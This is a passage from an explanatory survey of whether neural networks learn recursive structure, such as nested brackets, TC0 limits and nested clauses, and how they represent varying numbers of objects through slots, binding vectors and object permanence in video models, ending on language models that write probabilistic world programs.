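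A network that reuses one mechanism at every level of nesting can still fail at great depth, just as a recursive program fails when it runs out of memory. If networks trained on nesting up to depth five fail at six, and those trained up to depth ten fail at eleven, they have probably learned each depth separately. If a network trained up to depth five handles six, seven and eight and then gradually gets worse, a single mechanism with limited memory is the better explanation.

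## Do neural networks learn recursive structure?

A network trained on nested sentences can learn a general recursive procedure, which works at any depth until memory runs out. It can instead learn a bounded procedure, which handles every combination up to some depth and then fails, or a store of patterns, which works only on sentences that resemble the training text. All three can score almost perfectly on ordinary test sentences, because few of those are deeply nested.

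### Matching brackets

A program can check whether `([][()])` is properly nested by reading from left to right and keeping a stack, a list that changes only at its end. It adds each opening bracket to the stack. At each closing bracket it removes the last item, which must be an opening bracket of the same type. The string passes if the stack is empty at the end.

| Symbol read | `(` | `[` | `]` | `[` | `(` | `)` | `]` | `)` |
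|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack afterwards | `(` | `( [` | `(` | `( [` | `( [ (` | `( [` | `(` | empty |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A counter can replace the stack when there is only one type of bracket, because only the depth matters. With two types, a separate counter for each isn't enough, because both counts return to zero in `([)]` even though its brackets aren't properly nested.

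*Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (2018) tests LSTMs on nested brackets of two types because two types are enough to represent the nesting in any context-free grammar. This follows from Chomsky and Schützenberger's theorem that one can obtain every context-free language from nested brackets by keeping the strings that pass a simple check and then renaming or deleting symbols.

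If nesting depth is limited, a machine can match brackets without a stack. With two types of bracket and at most ten levels, a stack would have 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 possible contents, so a machine with 2,047 states and no other memory is enough. With 20 types, it would need about 11 trillion states. A small network that handles all of these cases can't have stored a separate response to each, so it must reuse some computation across them, even if it fails at level eleven.

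Transformers process all the symbols at once through a fixed number of layers, without keeping a stack. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from other positions. These operations are enough to match brackets in two stages. The network first subtracts the number of closings so far from the number of openings so far to get the depth at each position. Attention then links each closing bracket to the most recent opening bracket at the same level. In the example, the second `]` closes level 2. The second and fourth symbols both open that level, and the fourth is more recent, so it is the match. The method works at any depth, provided the network's numbers are precise enough to tell all the depths and positions apart.

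### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists usually let the precision of a transformer's numbers grow with the logarithm of the input's length. In one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can then solve only problems in the class TC⁰, as Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) explain in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, where each gate can count how many of its inputs are 1 and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length.

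Matching brackets is in TC⁰ at any depth. Evaluating nested formulas such as ((true and false) or (not false)) probably isn't, though this rests on an unproven conjecture. So in one pass, a transformer may be able to find the structure of a deeply nested formula but not compute its value.

The limit concerns inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how many layers are enough for a given length in the case of regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Each symbol acts as a table that gives the next state for every current state, and two neighbouring tables combine into one. Ten rounds of combining in pairs therefore cover 1,024 symbols, and doubling the length adds one round. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for strings of 107 symbols and 80 layers for about 440,000. A looped transformer,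 which repeats the same block of layers more times for longer inputs, has no such limit.

*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) extended this to every context-free language. A lopsided parse tree for a 1,000-word sentence can have nearly 1,000 levels, and working up from the bottom would take a round for each. The paper's method instead cuts the tree near its middle, then cuts the pieces again, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. The tree isn't given in advance, so the network tries every possible cut at once, using blank symbols added to the input as workspace. The number of blanks grows like N⁶ for an input of N symbols, which is about a trillion for 100 symbols. If every string has only one parse, N³ blanks are enough, or about a million for 100 symbols, but the network has to loop somewhat more.

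These proofs assume an idealised form of attention, and they show that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them. When Jerad and colleagues trained such networks, looping and blanks improved accuracy on the harder languages by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

### Writing down intermediate steps

A language model can also write out intermediate results and read them back, which researchers call chain of thought. To evaluate a formula, it can repeatedly replace an innermost bracketed expression with its value. In principle, a transformer that writes enough steps can carry out any computation.

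Kraus and colleagues show that a trained network may not have this power. They require the network to learn from examples up to some length and then handle longer ones correctly. With a fixed set of symbols, their theory guarantees this only for problems in TC⁰, the same class as without written steps. The theory assumes an idealised learner that picks a simple network consistent with all the shorter examples.

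One obstacle is finding the latest value of something that has changed many times. Suppose x goes from 3 to 5, back to 3, and to 5 again. If the text records only the values, the network has to find the last entry, but if it records the changes, the network can count two changes to 5 and one away from it, which means x is now 5. Kraus and colleagues combine this format with a unique label for every memory location and prove that their learner can then extend any computation to greater lengths, although the number of labels has to grow with the problem. In their experiments, transformers trained without these aids failed on longer formulas, and the aids improved the results.

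Another approach lets the model call itself on a subproblem. Each call runs in a fresh context, a separate stretch of text, and returns only the answer. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that if such calls can nest deeply, the model can solve any problem whose running time is exponential in the size of one context. If the nesting has a fixed limit, the calls offer no advantage over summarising a single context as it fills up.

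### Transformers trained on known grammars

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on strings from artificial grammars with seven levels. In the hardest grammars, each level below the top has three symbols, and every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level. The strings have up to 3⁶ = 729 symbols, and short stretches are ambiguous, so a parser has to consider the whole string.

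Given the first 50 symbols of a new string, the best networks nearly always completed it grammatically. Their next-symbol probabilities were also very close to the grammar's. One of the grammars generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings, so the networks can't have memorised them.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the parse tree using probes, which are simple functions trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. For the hardest grammar, probes identified the symbols above each position in the tree with 93% to 100% accuracy, depending on the level, compared with 45% to 71% for an untrained network. Attention also tended to link the end of each phrase to the ends of neighbouring phrases. A standard parser needs the same links to combine phrases into larger ones. For example, if symbols 1 to 4 form a B, symbols 5 to 9 form a C, and A can become B C, then symbols 1 to 9 can form an A.

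Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that the networks do something like this parsing. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) supports this by constructing transformers that carry out the calculation without needing exponentially many parts. But probes and attention patterns don't show that a trained network uses the parse. No symbol in these grammars can contain itself, and every tree has seven levels, so a network with separate machinery for each level would do just as well. The results therefore support a bounded procedure but can't show whether it is general.

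### Do networks use the structure that probes find?

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* by intervening in two-layer transformers trained on bracket sequences. The basic version had 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. Nesting depth was easy to decode from the models' internal activity, and in the second layer each closing bracket attended almost entirely to its matching opening bracket.

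In harder versions of the task, blocking attention to the partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4. Removing the part of the activity that encoded depth had almost no effect, but interventions on the vectors that determine where attention goes suggested that depth helps the network find the partner. These results fit a method of counting first and then looking back, because the network may have finished using the depth by the time Sharma and colleagues removed it.

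Accuracy stayed above 99% on strings longer or more deeply nested than any in training. This suggests that the networks match brackets by reusing one mechanism at every level, at least over the range tested. But all of these networks were tiny, and the task depends on retrieving a single earlier symbol.

A second intervention seems to contradict the first, but it used a different task. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) removed depth from the last layer of a one-layer transformer, and the share of strings the model got entirely right fell almost to zero. In Singh's task, the different types of bracket may cross, so a closing bracket is legal whenever the counter for its type is above zero, and the network needs only these counters, not a stack. Depth is therefore the answer itself, whereas in Sharma's task it is at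 most a step towards the answer. Singh's result shows that the output depends on a counter.

Full-sized language models may contain several competing mechanisms for the same task. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examined models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters that made mistakes when closing brackets in code. Some components reliably predicted the right number of brackets, while others made wrong answers more likely. Strengthening the reliable components raised some models' accuracy from 0% to nearly 100%, so those models had learned a sound mechanism even though their original answers suggested otherwise.

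### Beyond the training range

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, and with simple recurrent networks that had a stack attached. The table gives the percentage of output symbols that the best of ten runs got right:

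| Task | Chance | Transformer | LSTM | Network with stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a count even? | 50 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 50 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 100 |
| Arithmetic with brackets | 20 | 32.5 | 59.2 | 96.1 |
| Duplicate a string | 50 | 52.8 | 57.6 | 52.8 |

On the arithmetic task, the network with a stack saved its current result when a bracket opened and retrieved it when the bracket closed. This is good evidence of a general recursive procedure, although the designers supplied the stack and the network only had to learn to use it. A stack returns items in reverse order, so it doesn't help with duplication. Adding a stack to a transformer also helps with natural language. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, found that transformers with a stack that can follow several parses at once generalised best on multiple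 tests of hierarchical grammar, after training on plain sentences.

Delétang's transformers had to answer in one pass, without written steps, and their failures on counting show that recursion wasn't their only problem. Later theory explains much of the pattern with C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier symbols and compare the counts. A C-RASP program can easily check whether brackets of one type are balanced, because the closings must never outnumber the openings and the totals must match at the end. But no C-RASP program can tell whether a count is even. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient test for whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, transformers generalized to much longer strings for languages that passed, and their accuracy collapsed for those that didn't. *Knee-Deep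 in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proved that deeper programs can do more, and its theory predicted how many layers transformers needed on a family of sequential tasks.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate how long the training strings must be to ensure generalization to longer strings for every task that transformers with two or more layers can learn. It gives exponential bounds on this length for a restricted class of low-precision transformers. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains polynomial bounds by measuring length after compression, so a block repeated a thousand times counts as one block plus the number of repetitions.

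Sequence length and nesting depth can also affect a network's accuracy differently. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained a small transformer on nested parentheses until its average error was very low. They then tested it on sequences with a growing number of either completed pairs in a row or unclosed parentheses. The correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in every case. The error stayed low as the number of completed pairs grew, but it rose with the number of unclosed parentheses.

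Training may leave this weakness in place because deeply nested strings are rare. If each bracket contains another with probability 0.4, only about one string in 9,500 has ten further levels inside the first, so mistakes on those strings barely affect the average error. The gradual rise in error suggests that the network uses one mechanism with limited reach rather than a separate one for each level.

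A model's error also depends on the grammar's probabilities. Schulz and colleagues proved that if a model handles a phrase the same way wherever it occurs, its total error per sentence is proportional to 1/(1 − R), where R is the average number of sentences directly inside each sentence. In the one-letter grammar that splits with probability p, R is 2p, so raising p from 0.4 to 0.49 makes the total error ten times as large.

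### Language models on nested problems

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested eleven open-weight language models on chains of small functions. For example, bell(x) might be door(x) + 1, door(x) might be lamp(x) + 3, and lamp(x) might be x + 2, so bell(4) is 10. When the models had to answer in one go, the best model reliably handled three levels, three models handled two, and seven handled one.

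Most of the models were much more accurate when they worked through one level per call. On chains of eight functions, eight models improved from 1–15% accuracy to 43–99%, while the other three stayed at 6% or below. One model still got 70% right with 24 functions, which corresponds to about 98.5% per level if errors are independent. These chains don't require a stack, because one can start with the innermost function and pass a single number to the next.

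*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) tested two models on branching expressions, which require suspending work on one part while evaluating another. One model wrote a single chain of thought, and the other opened a new context for each subexpression and returned the result. Both were nearly perfect on expressions like those in training. On deeper expressions, the single-chain model got steadily worse, while the model with separate contexts stayed accurate except on the longest problems, where some individual contexts were longer than any in training. In this setting, the evidence favours a general recursive procedure divided between the network, which learned to handle one level, and the nested contexts, which served as the stack.

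Reasoning models can get further without that arrangement, though not always reliably. In a very small test by Schulz and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Instant solved two of five arithmetic expressions nested seven deep, and all five expressions that were long but not deeply nested. The Thinking version solved all of them, possibly with a calculator.

Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, asked twelve models, most of them from 2025, to carry out the steps of abstract machines. The best, o3, got every part of the answer right on 28% of the tasks. GPT-5 solved 7% of the simplest stack tasks and 22% of those that needed a full Turing machine, so the results only partly support the paper's conclusion that accuracy falls as the machines become more powerful. The effect of length was clearer, with accuracy falling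 sharply on longer inputs. Results kept improving with more attempts and longer reasoning, without levelling off, which suggests that the models execute steps unreliably rather than that they have a fixed maximum depth.

### Clauses inside clauses

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested models on English sentences with up to six nested clauses. Half described plausible events, such as a dog chasing a cat. The rest had the same grammar but odd events, such as a mailman prescribing medicine. A reader who follows the grammar should do equally well on both. The table gives the percentage of easy questions, such as who did what, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered correctly:

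| Nested clauses | Plausible, direct answer | Odd, direct answer | Plausible, with reasoning | Odd, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

When the model answered directly, it relied more on familiar associations as the nesting got deeper. It seems to use a procedure that works only to a limited depth, and to fall back on stored patterns where that procedure fails. Written reasoning removed most of the gap on these questions, but accuracy on harder questions about causes and consequences was still only about 60% at six levels of nesting.

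People have trouble well before level six. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but most readers get lost in it. Linguists usually explain this by separating competence, the rules a speaker knows, from performance, which also depends on memory and attention. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that language models offer no good explanation of why the difficulty grows with each level. But models that answer directly also get gradually worse, so gradual decline alone doesn't distinguish them from people.

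Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 volunteers, who answered 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% of questions correctly on plausible sentences with one, two, three and four nested clauses. Each figure comes from three people answering six questions about one sentence, so the rise from 39% to 72% may be chance. With pencil and paper, a person can pair the innermost noun and verb, cross them out and repeat, which works at any depth. Someone who fails at three nested clauses without paper may therefore still know the general rule, and so may a network that has to answer in a single pass.

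## How do neural networks represent a varying number of objects?

A BLOG program adds an aircraft to a world by creating one more object with its own variables. A neural network has a fixed number of internal values at each step, so it needs another way to represent three objects in one picture and seven in the next. Some designers make the network describe objects one after another, and others divide its state into interchangeable compartments. Most language and video models have neither feature, so researchers have to find out what those models learned instead.

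### One object at a time

Eslami, Heess and colleagues (2016), in *Attend, Infer, Repeat*, started from a generative model much like those in BLOG. It draws a random number of objects, with each further object less likely than the last, gives each one an appearance and a position, and adds their pictures together. Eslami and colleagues then trained a network to run this process backwards, which is a form of amortised inference. Given an image, the network goes through a loop:

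1. It calculates the probability that there is another object to describe and flips a coin with that weight.
2. If the coin lands tails, it stops.
3. If the coin lands heads, it picks a position and size, encodes the appearance of that part of the image, and starts again with a record of the objects so far.

Suppose the loop can run at most three times, and the probabilities of continuing are 0.99, 0.7 and 0.1 in turn, regardless of which objects the network has already described. The network then assigns a probability of 1% to zero objects, 0.99 × 0.3 ≈ 30% to one, 62% to two and 7% to three. This is an approximate posterior distribution over the number of objects, like the one we calculated for the urn, rather than a single best guess. The distribution may be inaccurate.

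Eslami and colleagues trained the network on 60,000 unlabeled images, each containing zero, one or two handwritten digits. Describing another digit makes the reconstruction of the image more accurate but lowers the prior probability of the description, and balancing the two taught the network to count the digits correctly. The network scanned images in a different order after each training run, which does no harm because the numbering of the objects is arbitrary.

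On images with three digits, the network almost never got the count right, although both the generative model and the loop allowed for three. Eslami and colleagues think the part of the network that carries information from earlier steps had learned that a third digit never appears. In a variant, they gave the network the difference between the image and its reconstruction so far. A third digit then shows up as an unexplained patch, just as the first two do, and this version handled three digits well. An inference network can therefore learn a limit on the number of objects even when the generative model is open-universe.

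### Competing slots

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, represent all the objects at once. One part of the network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small area and its location. A fixed number of other vectors, the slots, start with random values and then go through several rounds, usually three:

1. The network calculates a score for how well each feature matches each slot.
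2. For each feature, it turns the scores into shares that sum to one across the slots. With three slots, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%.
3. It averages the features for each slot, weighted by that slot's shares, and uses the result to update the slot.

The slots compete for features because a bigger share for one leaves less for the others. If a slot starts slightly closer to the features of a red cube, it gets more of them, which moves it closer still in the next round. All slots use the same weights, so any slot can hold any object. The random starting values are necessary because two identical slots would stay identical. To train the network without labels, Locatello and colleagues draw a picture from each slot, combine the pictures and compare the result with the original image.

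The designer chooses the number of slots. Locatello and colleagues used seven for scenes with up to six objects, and the network learned to leave spare slots empty except for some background. They then gave it 11 slots, without retraining it, for scenes with up to ten objects, and it still separated the objects well.

When there are more objects than slots, the network can't leave any out, because every feature's shares have to sum to one. With ten objects and seven slots, at least one slot must combine parts of several objects. If a single vector describes both a red cube and a blue ball, it may be unclear which colour goes with which shape.

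This is close to the workaround of listing 100 possible aircraft and giving each an Exists variable. Slots have the advantage of being interchangeable, so training works the same whichever slot holds which object. In a version trained with labels, each slot also outputs a presence score between 0 and 1, but these scores don't determine a distribution over the number of objects. For example, two slots with scores of 0.5 could mean that there is definitely one object and the only doubt is which slot describes it. The slots could also be independent, in which case there are zero, one or two objects with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.

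*Adaptive Slot Attention* (2024) chooses which slots to keep for each image and stops the others from affecting the reconstruction. It matched or outperformed the best models with a fixed number of slots. However, it can't keep more slots than are available, and the reconstruction uses a single choice of slots rather than a range of possible counts. *MetaSlot* (2025) and *QASA* (2026) present other ways to vary the number of slots.

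### Do segmentation models make slots unnecessary?

A segmentation model outlines however many objects it finds in an image. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared two such models with slot methods on synthetic scenes of 11 to 23 objects. The segmentation models scored 63.8 and 69.7 out of 100 for how closely their outlines overlapped the true objects, and the best slot method scored 29.9. The segmentation models had an advantage because they learned from images with the objects already outlined, while slot methods try to discover objects without such examples. That advantage doesn't matter to someone who only needs the outlines. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that separating objects is largely solved, but deciding which of them matters for a task is still hard.

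*Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model answers questions about photographs better when it is given slots than when it is given a separate vector for every small patch of the image. With the patch vectors, the model scored 86.8 on a test with questions about whether particular objects are in a picture. The table shows one slot method's score on that test with the same language model, and how often a simple classifier could identify an object's category from its slot. For the last column, Dey and colleagues averaged the original patch vectors in the region that each slot covered.

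| Slots | Score on object presence | Category correct, from the slot (%) | Category correct, from averaged patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 82.3 | 49.1 | 61.2 |
| 64 | 83.7 | 66.4 | 74.6 |
| 144 | 83.2 | 68.9 | 77.7 |

A shortage of slots can't be the main problem, because the gap remains even with 144. The last column suggests that turning a region into a slot loses information that was in the patches. The gap was larger when the model had to locate an object from a description, where patches scored 67.4 and the best slot method 45.1. Dey and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from two patches whether they belong to the same object, and it did better than checking whether they were in the same slot. Networks can therefore represent which parts belong together without a separate slot for each object. Many of the errors that remained with ungrouped patches arose in the language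 model.

Slots now look like a poor choice for single photographs. But outlines and patches describe only one image, so they don't show whether the cup in this frame is the same cup as in the last one, which is a question of identity in an open-universe model. Some slot methods for video try to answer it by carrying each slot from one frame to the next, as *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes, so that a slot acts as a lasting name for an object.

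### Which country goes with Bob?

Suppose a language model reads that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. It has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a label, which they call a binding vector, to its representation of each word:

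activation at "France" = vector for France + label 1

activation at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + label 2

Alice and Bob carry matching labels, and the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose label matches his. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many texts. They then used it to swap the labels inside a model with 30 billion parameters, without changing the text:

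| Swapped labels | Correct about the first person (%) | Correct about the second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| The two countries | 0 | 3 |
| The two people | 0 | 1 |
| Both pairs | 97 | 99 |

Swapping one pair of labels makes the model choose the wrong country, and swapping the other pair too restores the correct match. When Feng and Steinhardt used random vectors instead, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher.

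This is good evidence for markers of identity that can be reassigned, one of the four signs of a program-like model. But each person had only one property, so the experiment can't show that a single marker carries all of a person's properties. The labels might also just record the order in which the pairs appeared. They don't simply encode each word's current location, since changing the model's position signals to move the words made little difference.

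### Twenty groups instead of two

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested the role of order on longer lists. In a short version of their experiment, a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. A second text has Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the activation at the last word of the second text into the run on the first. The answer then depends on what the copied activation contains:

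| Content of the copied activation | Answer about the first text |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair, here the second | jam |
| The name in the question, Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer, pie | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

The experiment used lists of 20 groups. In a model with 2 billion parameters, position determined the answer almost completely for the first and last groups, but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. There the model also used the name and the pointer, and many of its other answers came from groups close to the position it had been given. A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely. Nine models with up to 72 billion parameters showed the same mixture.

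A further test showed that the pointer isn't just a copy of the answer. When the second text said that Ann loves cod, which the first text doesn't mention, the model did not answer "cod". A pointer to an object that isn't in the first text fails, much as a name in BLOG can refer to nothing.

Retrieval by content is like using a description such as "the person who loves pie", which identifies someone only if nobody else loves pie. These experiments used a different name and food for each person, so they don't show what happens when a description fits two people.

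A language model's recall of facts like these declines gradually as the list grows, and the model has no fixed number of slots for them. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model can read before its recall falls halfway to chance. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, this number grew with size to the power of 0.82, so doubling the size raised it by about 77%. In a broader test of models with up to 12 billion parameters, it ranged from 3 to 24 pairs, the most the test could measure. Size was not the only factor, since one older family stayed between 3 and 6 pairs as its models grew from 0.4 to 12 billion parameters, while a newer model with 3 billion reached 24. The study covers only small open models and facts that never change.

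People also do worse as the number of things to remember grows. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), people's accuracy on explicit questions about stories fell from 87% to 65% as the stories included more entities and relations.

A model may store a fact without being able to use it for every purpose. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found in *Slot Machines* that when a 32-billion-parameter model reads about the second character in a list, its activity also encodes the first character's traits, in a separate format. The model uses this second copy to work out who came after whom and whether neighbouring characters conflict, but not to answer whether anyone in the list is tall. This may explain why most models they tested struggled with sentences like "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", where "food" has to be linked to two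 people at once. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled such sentences correctly.

Facts can also change as a text goes on, and *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines whether models keep up. A model might update a record of each object as it reads, or it might combine the relevant facts only when a question requires it, as in lazy evaluation. Recall tests like the one by Ravulapalli and Chadha can't distinguish these methods, because the facts in them don't change.

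Most of these experiments give each entity its own name, so the entities are more like BLOG's guaranteed objects than its unknown ones. A model may give sensible probabilities when someone asks how many people were in a room, but the experiments on binding don't show whether it has an internal distribution over that number. They also don't test identity uncertainty, such as whether "Bob" and "Robert" are the same person.

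### Objects out of sight

When an object moves behind a screen, a video model has to keep track of whether it still exists and which object it is. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, studied V-JEPA 2, which has an encoder that represents what is visible and a predictor that fills in what is hidden. They hid a moving ball and compared the prediction for the hidden region with the encoder's representations of two scenes, one with the ball still there and one with it gone. The prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases at the first step, but in 0% about a quarter of a second later. For a stationary ball, the figure averaged 41% after the first half-second.

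These figures are for one of three model sizes. The same model kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds when Xie and Alanwar also hid most of the rest of the picture, as in its original training. A weak trace of the ball remained in the prediction as well. But the predictor failed to use available information. After a ball went into a box and the box closed, a simple classifier could still tell from the encoder's output what was inside 3.5 seconds later. The same classifier found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes after half a second.

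The predictor kept the ball in 5% of scenes before brief extra training on synthetic scenes with boxes, and in 100% afterward. Training on natural video with temporarily hidden regions instead led it to mostly place a moving object where it had last been visible. Cosmos, a model that predicts video piece by piece, kept a stationary hidden object for over two seconds but lost one carried inside a moving container. An open-universe model handles an object in a moving container by making the object's position depend on the container's.

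In other tests, the camera turns away and comes back. *MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on objects that change while out of view, such as a walking pedestrian. Each model was scored from 0 to 1 on whether the object was recognisable when it should have reappeared, and the best reached 0.58. One model scored 0.33 partly because it barely moved the camera, so the object never left the picture. The score also measures existence more than identity, because the software looks for anything that fits a description such as "dog", so a different dog would count.

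*World Observer* (2026) distinguishes three failures that can occur when an object goes out of view. The object may be missing afterward (lost), it may not have changed in the meantime (frozen), or a different object may return in its place (impostor). To prevent these failures, the system generates a second view that keeps the object in frame, which gives it a continuous record of the object. *R2M-Bench* (2026) lists disappearance, replacement and gradual changes of identity as typical failures, even when the surrounding scene stays plausible. *SceneMemBench* (2026) includes tests in which the camera returns to familiar objects from a new angle, so that replaying old frames is not enough to pass. *LongWM-Bench* (2026) found, in 300 tasks lasting one to three minutes, that models with equally consistent appearance can differ greatly in what they retain when they revisit a place.

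Two identical objects are the clearest test of identity, because only their histories distinguish them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, gave 14 models the first half of a clip and had them generate the rest. In one clip, a ball is under the front one of three identical cups on a turntable, which then turns halfway round. Seedance 2.5 showed the rotation correctly but then lifted the cup now at the front, so it had tracked the front position instead of the cup. In another clip, three balls roll into a tunnel, and Gemini Omni Flash produced a fourth. That model edits the given clip frame by frame, so it is poorly suited to showing what happens next.

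Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1.5 million synthetic clips, and it got both of these cases right. Human judges ranked it third overall and first among the four models that directly continue a clip. The rankings measure preference rather than how often a model was correct, and the judges also considered natural motion and how well each video matched the prompt.

None of this shows whether video models represent uncertainty about how many objects there are. Xie and Alanwar's 92% is a share of scenes, not a probability the model assigned to the ball's existence. V-JEPA 2 makes a single prediction for the hidden region, so it can't assign separate probabilities to "one ball" and "no ball". Models that sample videos could do better. If a ball may have fallen through a hole behind a screen, we could sample a thousand continuations and count how many contain the ball. But the benchmarks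 score videos individually, so they can't show whether that share would be close to the right probability.

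## What happens when language models write the world model as a program?

A language model can write its world model as readable code, called an explicit world program. Researchers can read the program, run it, and change a line to see what happens, whereas they have to probe a video model's internal activity to find out whether it still represents a hidden ball. The program can also be replaced as soon as the world turns out to contain something new, which makes it a candidate for handling the hardest of the three kinds of openness, unknown kinds of object or variable.

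### A program for one canoe race

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people build a small mental model for each new situation and reason inside it. Ideally, a person would condition on everything they know, K, to get the probability of an answer A to a problem τ. That takes far too much computation, so the proposal replaces K with the relevant part of it, K′, and then with a small model M built from that part:

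P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | M)

Their Model Synthesis Architecture does this with a language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which writes a probabilistic program for each problem. In one of their examples, the text explains that canoe races depend on the athletes' strength and effort. Val and Gale lost the first race to Sam and Kay, but Val and Harper won the second against Sam and Ness. How strong is Sam, and how hard did Sam try in the first race? The system answers in five stages:

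1. It parses the text. Each result becomes an "observe" line and each question becomes a query. These lines call functions such as `lost` and `effort_level_in_race`, which don't exist yet.
2. It retrieves relevant background by writing out in English what the text leaves unsaid, for example that strength varies widely between athletes and that a team's speed is the average of its members' speeds.
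3. It draws a dependency graph, a list of which variables depend on which. Effort may depend on strength, and winning depends on team speed. The system produces eight versions of the background and graph, and the language model picks the best.
4. It writes the program, which has to define every function that the first stage used.
5. It runs inference by rejection sampling, which reruns the program and keeps the runs that match the observed results.

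In plainer notation, the core of such a program looks like this:

```
strength = mem(function of athlete: a random strength)
effort   = mem(function of athlete, race: a random effort)
speed(athlete, race)   = strength(athlete) × effort(athlete, race)
team_speed(team, race) = average speed of the team's members
observe team_speed(Sam and Kay, 1)    > team_speed(Val and Gale, 1)
observe team_speed(Val and Harper, 2) > team_speed(Sam and Ness, 2)
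return strength(Sam), effort(Sam, 1)
```

Memoization keeps Sam's strength the same in both races, while effort gets a new value for each race.

We can see what the results imply by simplifying the model. Suppose each of the six athletes is either strong or weak, everyone always tries equally hard, and a team needs more strong members than its opponent to win. Only two of the 64 possible worlds fit both results. In both worlds, Kay and Harper are strong, Gale and Ness are weak, and Sam and Val are equally strong or equally weak. With effort back in the model, the conclusions are less certain, because a strong athlete may not have tried hard in a race.

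The second and third stages are the main advance over *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), which also used a language model to translate sentences into probabilistic code. That method covered cases where the text stated all the structure the program needed. In the newer system, the language model has to supply the missing variables and connections from its background knowledge.

### Three experiments with human judges

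Wong and colleagues tested the system on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. For each story, participants answered eight questions about strength, effort or shooting accuracy, and future matches. They clicked five times on a scale for each answer to show how uncertain they were.

In the first experiment, 78 people read detailed descriptions of how each sport works. In the second, 80 people read the same kinds of results with brief descriptions that named the important variables but didn't explain how they interact. For the third, 20 other people acted as sports commentators and added new facts that would change their predictions. One wrote that an athlete had taken an energy drink, and another that Kay had pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match. Another 20 people then judged nine stories that included comments like these.

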